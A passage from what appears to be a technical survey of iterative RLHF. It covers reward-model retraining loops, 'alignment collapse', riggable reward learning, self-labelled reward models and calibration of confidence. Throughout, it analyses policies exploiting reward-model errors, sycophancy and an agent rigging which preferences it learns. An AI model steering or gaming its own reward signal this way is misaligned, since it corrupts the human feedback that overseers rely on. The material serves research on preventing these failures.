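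## When the reward model is retrained on the policy's outputs

A frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses become less like the ones people judged. In iterative RLHF, developers therefore repeatedly collect human judgments of the policy's new responses, refit the reward model, and train the policy again. The policy influences the reward model that will score it next, because it generates the responses people judge.

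In the three-response example, one round of retraining would correct the score of C. Once C makes up 46% of outputs, many of the new comparisons include it. People usually reject it, so its score drops to about −1. This works because the reward model in the example has a separate score for every response. A real reward model has to generalize across responses, so correcting the score of one can make the score of another wrong.

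### A leader and a follower

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the policy, with parameters θ. The follower is the reward model, whose parameters φ minimize its prediction loss on the policy's outputs. If φ∗(θ) is the reward model that results from retraining on the outputs of policy θ, the leader's full objective is

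F(θ) = J(θ, φ∗(θ)),

where J is the expected proxy reward minus the KL penalty. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇F = ∇_θJ + (dφ∗/dθ)ᵀ·∇_φJ.

The term ∇_θJ is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as a constant. The other term, the steering term, measures how a change in the policy would alter the retrained reward model and, through it, the policy's score.

To make the steering term easier to interpret, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. The influence of a response y is

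I(y) = −H⁻¹·∇_φℓ(y; φ∗),

where ℓ is the reward model's loss on that response and H is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. I(y) is the direction and rate at which the fitted parameters move when y gets slightly more weight in the training data. Making y more likely gives it more weight, so

dφ∗/dθ = E[I(y)·(∇_θ log π(y))ᵀ].

The steering term then has the same form as a policy gradient, and the two terms combine into an ordinary update with the reward

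r̃(y) = r(y) + g·I(y),

where g is the average of ∇_φr over the policy's outputs. A response earns a bonus if retraining on it would raise the scores of the policy's outputs in general, and a deduction if it would lower them.

Standard algorithms such as PPO optimize only r(y). Gauthier and colleagues argue that optimizing only r(y) causes what they call alignment collapse: the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors. Even when retraining does correct an error, the policy may already be exploiting another.

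The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees that retraining has a single best result. This assumption is false for neural networks, and in one of the paper's experiments it failed at all 81 points where the researchers checked it. A version of the result also covers comparisons between a response from the policy and one from the reference policy.

### A reward model that can only score by length

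One of the paper's experiments uses a linear reward model, and a one-dimensional version of the experiment can be solved by hand. Suppose a response is described only by its length y, and its true reward is U(y) = 10·exp(−0.3(y − 2)²), which is highest at y = 2. The reward model can only predict rewards of the form w·y, and a penalty of 0.1y² replaces the KL penalty.

A policy that treats w as fixed maximizes w·y − 0.1y² by choosing y = 5w. Refitting the reward model to that output gives w = U(y)/y. If developers refit it gradually, the process settles where both equations hold, at a length of 3.96.

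| Training | Length y | Weight w | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model frozen at w = 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Reward model retrained, steering term omitted | 3.96 | 0.79 | 3.14 |
| Reward model retrained, steering term included | 1.94 | 5.16 | 9.99 |

In the middle row, the reward model scores the policy's output exactly right, so a test on current outputs would find no error. But its slope is wrong, because it predicts that reward rises with response length when the true reward falls steeply. The standard gradient is zero at this point, but the steering term is −4.5, which would push the policy towards shorter responses.

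The steering term helps here because the retrained reward model's score for the policy's output equals the true reward. The full objective is therefore U(y) − 0.1y², the true reward minus the cost. A similar result holds more generally, although Gauthier and colleagues do not derive it. When developers fit a model with a free constant by least squares, its errors on the training data average zero. If those data are the policy's outputs, labelled with their true rewards, the average score after retraining equals the average true reward.

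This argument depends on accurate labels. If people overrate some responses, a policy trained with the steering term will maximize their mistaken ratings. The argument also fails when the labels are comparisons, because comparisons do not determine the constant. Gauthier and colleagues say that a policy trained with the full gradient would correct itself, but they also describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards overestimates. These claims can both be true only under different assumptions about the labels and the reward model.

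### The remedy and its tests

The remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering bonus to the policy's objective with a weight γ. Computing H⁻¹ is infeasible for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues replace H with the identity matrix. They also replace g with the gradient of the same response's score, and use the current reward model instead of a fully retrained one. For squared-error training, the bonus becomes

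−(r(y) − U(y))·‖∇_φr(y)‖².

This "relaxed" correction penalizes overrated responses and favours underrated ones. Unlike the exact steering term, it gives no bonus for raising the scores of other responses.

However, the formula contains the true reward U, and a developer who knew U could train on it directly. A "lookahead" version instead uses the last retraining to estimate the error. For numerical ratings, it uses r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y), the change in the response's score from one version of the reward model to the next. If retraining lowered the score, the old score was probably too high, and the new one may be too.

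In the linear experiment, the policy chose 50 numbers, only three of which affected the true reward. Without the correction, it increasingly exploited the other 47 and the true reward dropped. In a second experiment, the policy chose ten numbers, and the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, retrained over 4,000 rounds on the 50 most recent outputs. The standard policy approached the optimum and then drifted away, while the FPO policy reached it. Both experiments used the relaxed correction, so FPO, unlike the standard method, had direct access to the true reward during policy training.

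In further tests of the standard method, widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Storing the last 500 outputs instead of one did not reliably prevent it, but keeping every past output let the standard policy approach the optimum. In these tests, then, omitting the steering term caused collapse only when the reward model was both too simple for the task and trained on just the recent outputs.

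Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter language model, for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses and learned from the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. The reward model's scoring layer then learned from a comparison between that response and a reference response. A separate model judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the relaxed version beat the standard method in 63% of comparisons and the lookahead version in 55%. The lookahead result is uncertain because 374 comparisons were ties and each method had only one training run. The lookahead version's estimates had the same sign as the true error in 93% of cases.

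The "human" preferences came from a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and favoured responses to which that model assigned high probability. The policy started from the same model, so the true reward largely measured how typical a response was of the starting model. The researchers did not compare the trained policies with the starting model on TruthfulQA. The relaxed version also used the preference source to evaluate all eight responses, while the standard method used it only to label the response it had chosen. A control that selected responses by the source's preference alone would have shown whether this extra information explains the gain.

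### Ignoring the loop is different from cutting it

Ordinary practice amounts to a stop-gradient on φ∗(θ). The policy's gradient ignores how its outputs affect the reward model, but those outputs still change the reward model through the training data. Truncating gradients in image generators had a similar limitation, because the early sampling steps changed despite the truncation.

Developers can remove the policy's influence on the reward model by freezing the reward model or refitting it only on data that the policy did not affect. Then dφ∗/dθ is zero, so the steering term vanishes and the standard policy gradient is the full gradient. The evidence for alignment collapse therefore counts against ignoring this influence while it exists, but not against removing it. Gauthier and colleagues did not compare their method with a frozen reward model.

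Cutting has a drawback here because it discards new human judgements, which are real data. In the length example, the frozen reward model gave the worst result.

Keeping all past data dilutes the current policy's influence on the training data but doesn't remove the feedback loop, because earlier versions of the policy generated that data. In the neural network experiment, each round added five outputs. When the training set was limited to 50 outputs, the latest round supplied a tenth of it. When the training set included the full history, the latest round supplied only 0.025% by the end.

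Another compromise is to collect all the judgements in advance and let the policy affect only which of them the reward model learns from. Krishna and Sahoo tested this in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024), using a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They paused training, picked the 2,000 existing comparisons whose responses most resembled the policy's current outputs, and fine-tuned the reward model on them. After two rounds, the policies beat one trained with 2,000 random comparisons 53% to 59% of the time, depending on how they measured resemblance. Against a policy whose reward model had learned from 75,000 comparisons, two of the four variants won 55% of the time and the other two 41%. A language model judged the results, and two rounds are too few to reveal a slow collapse. This design can't correct an error on a response like C if the original comparisons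 contain nothing similar.

### Reward learning that an agent cannot influence

An older line of work starts from the opposite worry, that an agent will take its influence into account and exploit it. Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, study agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. They describe learning as a rule that turns each history of actions and observations into a probability distribution over reward functions. The rule is unriggable if the agent cannot change the expected final distribution by choosing a different policy. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. With μ for a possible environment and h for the history, this means

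P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ)·P(μ|h),

where P(R|μ) does not depend on what the agent does. An uninfluenceable rule is always unriggable.

For example, suppose a writing assistant can consult one of two panels. One panel likes short texts and the other likes long ones, and the assistant adopts the preference of whichever panel it consults. It can earn 0.6 by writing short texts for the first panel or 0.9 by writing long texts for the second, so it consults the second. It would do so even if consulting that panel lowered its reward by 0.1 under either preference, because 0.8 is still more than 0.6. But it would then earn 0.1 less, under both preferences, than if it had consulted the first panel and written long texts anyway. Armstrong and colleagues prove that agents with riggable learning rules can make choices that are worse than an available alternative under every reward function they consider possible.

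Developers could make the rule uninfluenceable by tossing a coin beforehand to decide which panel's preference counts. The assistant would still have a reason to ask about the result, but asking could not change it.

Iterative RLHF would be uninfluenceable if people's preferences were fixed and the learner kept a full posterior distribution over reward functions, including the correct one. The policy's outputs would then only determine which questions people answer. In the length example, preferences are fixed but the reward model is too simple. Refitting it on responses of length 5 gives w = 0.13, and on responses of length 1.94 gives w = 5.16, so the policy changes the reward model even though preferences stay the same. If the policy's outputs can also persuade or mislead the people who judge them, it can influence the labels too.

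A policy trained with the standard gradient, which omits the steering term, may therefore distort its reward model by accident, but it gets no reward for doing so. Gauthier and colleagues give this advantage little attention. Including the exact term would reward influence over the reward model, which is dangerous when labels are unreliable. The relaxed correction carries less of this risk because it only adjusts a response's score towards its label.

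### Retraining on the reward model's own scores

Human judgements are expensive, so some developers retrain the reward model on the policy's outputs without collecting new ones. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that gives the reward model an additional output, V(x), which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score above V(x) become positive examples and those below it become negative ones. SAVE discards responses that score too close to V(x), using a threshold that loosens during training, and then updates the reward model to push the scores of positive and negative examples further apart.

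The update uses two stop-gradients. One holds V(x), the dividing line, constant while the scores change, so the reward model cannot reduce its loss by moving that line. The other holds the scores constant while V(x) is fitted to the average score.

Wang and colleagues interpret the process as a minimax problem,

min over the reward model, max over the policy, of the reward model's loss minus a KL penalty.

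In this interpretation, the policy searches for responses on which the reward model does badly, and the reward model is trained on them. The reward model is now the outer player, the reverse of its role in Gauthier and colleagues' game. SAVE's reward-model update is a stop-gradient approximation to the outer problem, which omits the term for how the policy would change in response. In an exact minimax problem, that term would be zero if the policy already maximized the objective, because a small change in the policy would have no first-order effect on the objective.

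But the policy in SAVE maximizes its score, not the reward model's loss. Wang and colleagues prove that the two goals agree locally if higher scores expose the reward model's errors, those errors raise its loss, and the KL penalty does not outweigh the effect.

The condition that errors raise the loss is doubtful, because the labels come from the reward model itself. In the group with two A responses, one B and one C, the average score is 1.25, so SAVE labels C as positive and the other three as negative. A strict threshold might exclude the two A responses, whose scores are close to the average, but it would keep B and C. The loss on C is only 0.16, and the update raises C's score further.

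SAVE did raise mean accuracy across six reward-model benchmarks, from 76.0% to 77.3%. Training policies with the improved reward model raised their length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 54.2%, and their win rate on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a set of difficult prompts, from 30.2% to 33.9%. But average accuracy could rise slightly even if self-labelling strengthened the reward model's confident mistakes, because self-labelling can also improve a model that is usually right.

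*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also uses labels from the reward model's own scores, but its system, R2M, adds information from inside the policy. A small attention module combines the policy's last-layer activations with the reward model's own representation of the response. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group and labels the higher one as preferred. It trains the attention module and the scoring layer on these pairs, with an extra loss term that widens the gaps between scores. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

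The table gives win rates for policies trained with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. RLOO's baseline for each response is the average score of the other responses in its group. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for response length.

| Reward model during training | Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Pythia-2.8B, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
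| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own labels | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without retraining | 15.8% | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Retraining on self-generated labels alone helped a little on general instructions but lowered the summarization win rate by more than eight points. R2M did better than the frozen reward model in all three settings. When the researchers replaced the policy's activations with random noise, Llama-3-8B's win rate dropped to 25.4%, so the benefit depended on what the activations contained. The paper reports that activations in the policy's deeper layers are more alike for responses with the same human preference label, which may be how R2M gains information without new judgements.

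R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons, from 72.3% to 77.4% with Qwen2.5 and 78.6% with Llama-3. Those comparisons are not drawn from the policy's latest outputs, where reward hacking would appear. R2M's policies moved further from the reference policy and earned higher scores, but the reward model that produced the scores was changing with the policy, so the higher scores could still reflect reward hacking. In the group of four, R2M would choose C as the preferred response and B as the rejected one, as SAVE would.

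### Retraining on measured outcomes

LM2LM, a system outside RLHF, shows what real feedback can add. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* to train a 27-billion-parameter policy to propose changes to how other language models are trained. The true reward for a proposal can be measured by training a model with the change and seeing whether it improves, but the researchers estimated that doing this for every proposal would have taken over a million GPU-hours. LM2LM instead uses a frozen language model, GPT-6-sol, as the reward model. It reads the records of 100 real experiments and predicts how much each proposal would help.

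After training steps 16, 40 and 64, Lin and colleagues carried out the current proposals that the reward model rated highest and added the measured results to its records. This recalibration changed the reward model's predictions but not its parameters. By step 96, the gap between predicted and real reward, on a scale adjusted for each task, was about 2.0 with the original records and 0.85 with recalibration. A fourth round of experiments reduced the gap to 0.17 by step 128.

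Recalibration also helped preserve the ranking of proposals, which matters more for the policy's update than the average error. With fixed records, the reward model ordered 72% of pairs correctly at first but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. With recalibration, it still ordered 61% correctly. Part of this difference could be because the two policies made different proposals. To check, the researchers scored LM2LM's proposals at step 96 using only the original records, and accuracy dropped from 61% to 46%.

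In one case, the original reward model predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 from a change to the optimizer of NanoChat, a small language model, but the change actually caused a loss of 1.46. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that included this change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. With recalibration, the first round of experiments exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%.

The gain depended heavily on which proposals the researchers tested. With 200 real experiments in total, testing the highest-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.1 thousandths in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testing randomly chosen proposals from the current policy gave 10.8, and adding 100 random experiments at the start, with no later recalibration, gave 14.8. Training is about to make the highest-rated proposals more common, so errors in their scores do the most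 damage.

Like ordinary RLHF, LM2LM omits the steering term, and its policy influences which experiments enter the records. It still avoided collapse for 128 steps. It kept all its earlier records, which also prevented collapse in Gauthier and colleagues' small experiment, and every new record contained a measured result. Lin and colleagues do have the policy practise on invented histories, with predicted gains in place of real ones, but they keep these out of the reward model's records so that predictions don't become evidence for later predictions.

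In RLHF, the closest equivalent would be to ask people to judge the policy's highest-scoring responses and add those judgements to the existing comparisons. But human judgements are less dependable than measured results. If people and the reward model overrate a response for the same reason, such as its confident tone, the new labels will confirm the error.

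## What happens to calibration and uncertainty

A reward model that overrates a confident tone can teach the policy to express more certainty than its answers justify. Researchers call this a loss of calibration, but the term also fits two earlier faults. The reward model's probabilities may be wrong, for instance if it predicts that 95% of people will prefer a response that only 60% prefer. Or its uncertainty estimates may be accurate but never reach the policy, because training uses a single score. Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place.

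### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort N predictions into bins by stated confidence. For each bin B_m they compare the average confidence, conf(B_m), with the share of correct predictions, acc(B_m), and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/N)·|acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
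|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0.20 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5·0.20 + 0.3·0 + 0.2·0.10 = 0.12.

This model is right 68 times out of 100, so it could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 68%, which would not help users decide which answers to doubt. The AUC measures how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than a guess at telling them apart.

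For a reward model, the predictions are preference probabilities and the outcomes are people's choices. Its ECE depends on which pairs of responses it is tested on. In the three-response example, the reward model is exactly right about A and B, but it predicts that people will choose C over A 88% of the time when they do so 12% of the time. The same reward model has an ECE of 0.03 on pairs of different responses from the reference policy and 0.69 on such pairs from the policy optimized at β = 0.5.

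Temperature scaling, a common way to correct calibration, multiplies every score by one constant chosen to fit held-out comparisons. On pairs from the reference policy, the best constant is 0.69, which has the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 0.73. C's share drops from 46% to 18%, and the true reward rises from 0.05 to 0.52. But C still has the highest score, because multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the responses.

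### Width and coverage of cut posteriors

A plug-in score ignores all uncertainty about the reward. Lipman and Rodriguez's linear example lets us calculate how this affects coverage, the rate at which intervals contain the true value. If both stages contribute the same variance, the nominal 95% intervals from a two-step analysis have 83% coverage. If the first stage contributes nine times as much variance as the second, coverage is 46%.

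The cut posterior restores the missing variance, and its intervals reach 95% coverage if the analyst has assumed the right noise levels. If the analyst assumes that the two stages are equally noisy, but the first has twice the assumed standard deviation, coverage falls to 78%. A cut passes on the first module's uncertainty estimate even when that estimate is wrong, so in RLHF it would also pass on a reward model's overconfidence.

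The cut posterior also ignores any information the second module contains about the first, so its intervals are wider. For example, Frazier and Nott estimate a mean from 100 trustworthy and 1,000 suspect observations. If each observation has a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval is the estimate ± 0.20 for the cut posterior and ± 0.06 for the full posterior. If the suspect data shift the full posterior's estimate by 0.05, its expected squared error is still only a third of the cut posterior's, but its intervals contain the true mean just 62% of the time, compared with 95% for the cut posterior. The choice therefore depends on whether the analyst needs a more accurate estimate or better-calibrated intervals.

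A cut discards little information when the second module contains little. For their House of Representatives example, Lipman and Rodriguez show that, with a suitable first-stage prior, the KL divergence from the cut posterior to the joint posterior is at most −log p, where p is the joint posterior probability that none of the 21 explanatory variables matters. If p is 0.9, the divergence is at most 0.11.

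However, a wide posterior is not always trustworthy. In the same House analysis, the joint posterior spread its probability over more combinations of variables than either alternative but produced the least plausible results. We can compare the posteriors' widths in this example but not their coverage, because the right answer is unknown. Lipman and Rodriguez would like better tools for measuring how a cut affects uncertainty.

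A partial cut changes where the posterior is centred as well as how wide it is. Kock, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals*, study models that describe several quantities separately from the dependence between them. They give each quantity its own influence parameter, from 0 for a complete cut to 1 for no cut. As the data grow, the posterior settles on parameter values that depend on these settings. By contrast, raising a whole likelihood to a power usually changes only the posterior's width. In RLHF, the KL weight β can change which response the policy favours as well as the policy's spread. In the running example, the favoured response is A at β = 1 and C at β = 0.25.

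Kock and colleagues choose the influence parameters by an outside criterion, such as predictive accuracy. If a quantity's model is correct, its influence parameter hardly matters in large samples, and the data cannot identify a best value. Good predictions do not guarantee that intervals have correct coverage, so a developer who tuned a partial cut by predictive accuracy would still have to check the intervals.

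Their computations also show that a stop-gradient can preserve uncertainty. They fit all the parts in a single optimization and use stop-gradients to keep the second module's loss from changing the shared parameters. But the value they detach is a new random draw at every step, so the second module still learns how uncertain those parameters are.

### What clipping and discounting leave out

Clipping discards information about the strength of preferences. A ceiling of 1 makes scores of 1 and 3 equal, although the original difference predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. GRPO loses similar information when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, responses with scores of 0 and 0.1 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do responses with scores of 0 and 3, although the predicted preferences for the higher-scoring response are 52%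 and 95%. Developers can still log the original scores for monitoring, since this information is lost only in the update.

Uncertainty penalties do use the reward model's uncertainty in training, but they treat it the same way as low quality. In the running example, the pessimistic effective reward turns a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 into a score of −1. A response with a mean of −1 and no uncertainty gets the same score. The policy learns to avoid both, and nothing in its training teaches it to tell a user that it is unsure. UARM, which shrinks the advantages of responses with wide prediction intervals, has the same limitation. The uncertainty affects how much the policy learns from a response, but it isn't expressed in the answer.

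### Pessimism with an overconfident reward model

An uncertainty penalty works only as well as the uncertainty estimate behind it. Suppose the reward model reports a standard deviation of 0.5 for C instead of 2. At β = 0.5, the penalty is then 0.25 instead of 4, because it depends on the square of the standard deviation. C's score falls only to 2.75, and C still makes up 34% of outputs. The expected true reward is 0.27, compared with 0.92 under the better estimate of 2.

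Calibrating the uncertainty on held-out data helps only to a limited extent. The 90% guarantee that Pan and colleagues prove for UARM's intervals is an average over all responses. Suppose the intervals contain 91% of the ratings for responses A and B, but never the rating for response C. While C makes up 1% of responses, overall coverage is 90%, which meets the guarantee. Once C makes up 46%, coverage falls to about 50%.

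Pan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response. The proof assumes, among other things, that the predicted quantiles converge to those of the true distribution of ratings. A reward model that badly misjudges C does not meet this condition for C, where the guarantee would be most useful.

### Correct rewards can also cause overconfidence

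A policy's token probabilities may stop matching its accuracy even when the reward contains no errors. Consider a set of questions with two possible answers. On each question, the reference policy gives one answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is right 70% of the time. A program correctly awards 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If the policy cannot distinguish the harder questions from the easier ones, the more probable answer receives an average reward of 0.7 and the other receives 0.3.

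The closed form for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favourite by exp(0.4/β). At β = 0.5, the favourite's probability rises from 70% to 84%. It is still right only 70% of the time, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.14. Sampled answers become more accurate, from 58% to 64% correct, because the policy chooses its favourite more often. The reward encourages the policy to choose the more likely answer, but doesn't measure whether each answer's probability matches its chance of being right. With β = 2, the favourite's probability would rise only to 74%.

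No cut, stop-gradient or penalty on doubtful scores would prevent this, because there is no reward-model error to block. Developers can instead reward calibration directly or correct the policy's probabilities after training.

### A test with a sycophantic reward

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training on a deliberately bad reward miscalibrates token probabilities. The prompts contained a planted wrong answer, and Qwen3-8B earned +1 for agreeing with it, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Sahoo trained the model with GRPO for 750 steps, using a KL weight of 0.1, and compared it with the original and with a copy fine-tuned on 3,000 questions with correct answers. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and Sahoo used the probability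 a model gave its chosen option as the measure of its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (95% interval) | Largest gap in any bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 0.199 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 0.213 |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 0.223 |

The ECE rose by 0.006 relative to the original model (p = 0.38) and by about 0.005 relative to the fine-tuned one (p = 0.41). Neither change is the collapse that the paper's title describes, and neither is statistically significant. Sahoo acknowledges the lack of significance and describes the result as a direction rather than an established effect. Each interval spans about 0.05, so the experiment could only have detected a much larger change.

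The training may also have been too weak. Before it began, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo uses a rise in the training loss to infer that the policy shifted, but the loss does not measure how often the model agreed with wrong answers.

Sahoo then applied matrix scaling, which refits the option probabilities with a linear transformation of their logarithms. Fitted on 200 questions and tested on the other 800, it lowered the ECE of the model rewarded for agreeing from 0.107 to 0.042. The fine-tuned model's ECE after rescaling was 0.037, and Sahoo takes the remaining difference as a sign of damage that rescaling cannot repair. But the original model's ECE after rescaling was 0.060, so the model rewarded for agreeing was better calibrated than the original, which never received that reward.

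The reward in this experiment was a program, so the results do not show what happens when a learned reward model makes mistakes.

### Reward models that favour stated confidence

The evidence is stronger for the confidence that models express in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked language models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B trained with PPO and Tulu-2-7B trained with DPO gave mostly high ratings. Both models' ratings varied more before preference training.

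To find out why, the researchers took responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and appended random confidence ratings, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a response differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for responses that the dataset marks as the worse of a pair.

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs, neither of which needs to know whether an answer is correct. PPO-M fine-tunes an existing reward model before reinforcement learning. For each comparison, it creates a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of both responses, and minimizes

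L = −E[log σ(r(y_w,high) − r(y_w,low)) + log σ(r(y_l,low) − r(y_l,high))],

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence rating from the response, obtains a score r̂ for the rest, and compares it with a running average Δ of earlier scores. With the rating rescaled to s, between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

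r = r̂ + 2·(r̂ − Δ)·(s − 0.5).

If the running average is 1, a response with a score of 3 receives a reward of 4.6 when it states 90% confidence and 1.4 when it states 10%. A response with a score of 0 receives −0.8 at 90% confidence and +0.8 at 10%.

The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B on six sets of questions when it answered without reasoning first. The third row uses the same prompts as PPO-M, some of which ask for a confidence rating, but keeps the ordinary reward model.

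| Training | GSM8K | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Object counting | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.861 | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.505 | 0.431 |
| PPO | 0.884 | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.508 | 0.408 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.895 | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.497 | 0.495 |
| PPO-M | 0.839 | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.479 | 0.385 |
| PPO-C | 0.803 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.441 | 0.332 |

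In this table, ordinary PPO lowers the ECE on four of the six sets, although Leng and colleagues write that it makes calibration worse. When Llama3-8B reasoned before answering, PPO lowered the ECE on five of the six. With Mistral-7B and direct answers, PPO raised it on five of the six, by less than 0.02 each time.

Higher accuracy probably explains the lower ECE. On GSM8K with reasoning, PPO raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%, while its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. On that assumption, ECE fell because accuracy rose much more than confidence did. ECE can therefore improve even when a model's stated confidence increases.

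The best evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the policy comes from the two runs with confidence prompts, which differ only in the reward model. The ECE was higher on all six sets with the ordinary reward model than with PPO-M's. The ordinary reward model also made the ratings less informative. On CommonsenseQA, the AUC was 0.51 with that model and confidence prompts, compared with 0.58 for ordinary PPO.

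The repairs seem to have worked mainly by lowering confidence overall. On CommonsenseQA, the AUC was 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C, no better than the 0.59 before reinforcement learning. The policy's confidence ratings came closer to its average accuracy but did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Other abilities suffered little. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama3-8B scored 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C, compared with 8.00 for ordinary PPO and 7.34 before PPO. The researchers also report that adding the PPO-M loss to DPO lowered ECE without a loss of accuracy.

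### What a calibration reward should pay for

PPO-C's formula gives the policy no incentive to state moderate confidence, because the reward for a given response is linear in the stated confidence s. The policy therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating full confidence when the response's expected score is above average, and no confidence when it is below average.

A quadratic penalty avoids this problem. Let s be the model's stated confidence, let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be −(s − c)². If the answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected reward is highest at s = 0.7. But this rule needs a reliable way to check answers, which RLHF usually lacks.

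Without such a check, PPO-C calibrates the policy's confidence to the reward model's scores. In the running example, A and C both score above the reference policy's average of 0.63, so each gets the most reward by stating full confidence. C's lead over A then doubles from 2 points to 4, which has the same effect on their odds as halving β. A fix for overconfident language can therefore make a different reward-model error worse. PPO-M has a similar risk because its labels record which response people preferred, and people may prefer a wrong answer.

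In *Calibrating the Evaluator*, Liu (2026) applied calibration to the feedback given to an agent that chooses among 11 weighted prompting strategies. Another language model, the judge, compares each response with one from a fixed baseline strategy. In the usual procedure, a win multiplies the strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss by 0.96, even if the judge was almost undecided. In the calibrated version, the judge estimates the probability c that the response is better, and the weight changes by 0.08·(2c − 1). About 31% of the judge's estimates lay between 0.4 and 0.6, where this change is close to zero.

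Liu measured how strongly training on one type of task distorted the weights that the agent later learned on another. Calibration reduced the distortion by 20% in one direction and 49% in the other. The reductions were 14% and 21% when the usual procedure gave wins and losses equal step sizes. This is weak evidence about RLHF because the experiment had five runs and trained no model parameters, and the paper is inconsistent about which language models it used and how large the main effect was. The calibrated version also adds to the weights instead of multiplying them, so calibration may not be the only cause of the reduction. Still, passing on a probability preserves information that would be lost by passing on only the verdict.

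### Would a cut or a stop-gradient change calibration?

None of these experiments compares the calibration of otherwise identical policies trained with and without a cut, or with and without a stop-gradient. The calibration argument for either method therefore rests on theory and analogy with statistics.

In the usual RLHF setup, where the reward model is frozen and separate from the policy, adding a stop-gradient does not change the policy's updates, so it cannot affect the policy's calibration. If the policy and reward model share a network, a stop-gradient can keep the reward model's loss from changing the policy's token probabilities, but the policy's updates can still affect the reward model's calibration.

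A full cut posterior would change the policy, but users could not easily recognize uncertainty in its responses. In the running example, it produces C about as often as the plug-in policy does, and a user who receives a single response cannot see that the policies being averaged disagree. Developers would have to sample answers under several reward functions and compare them to reveal the disagreement.
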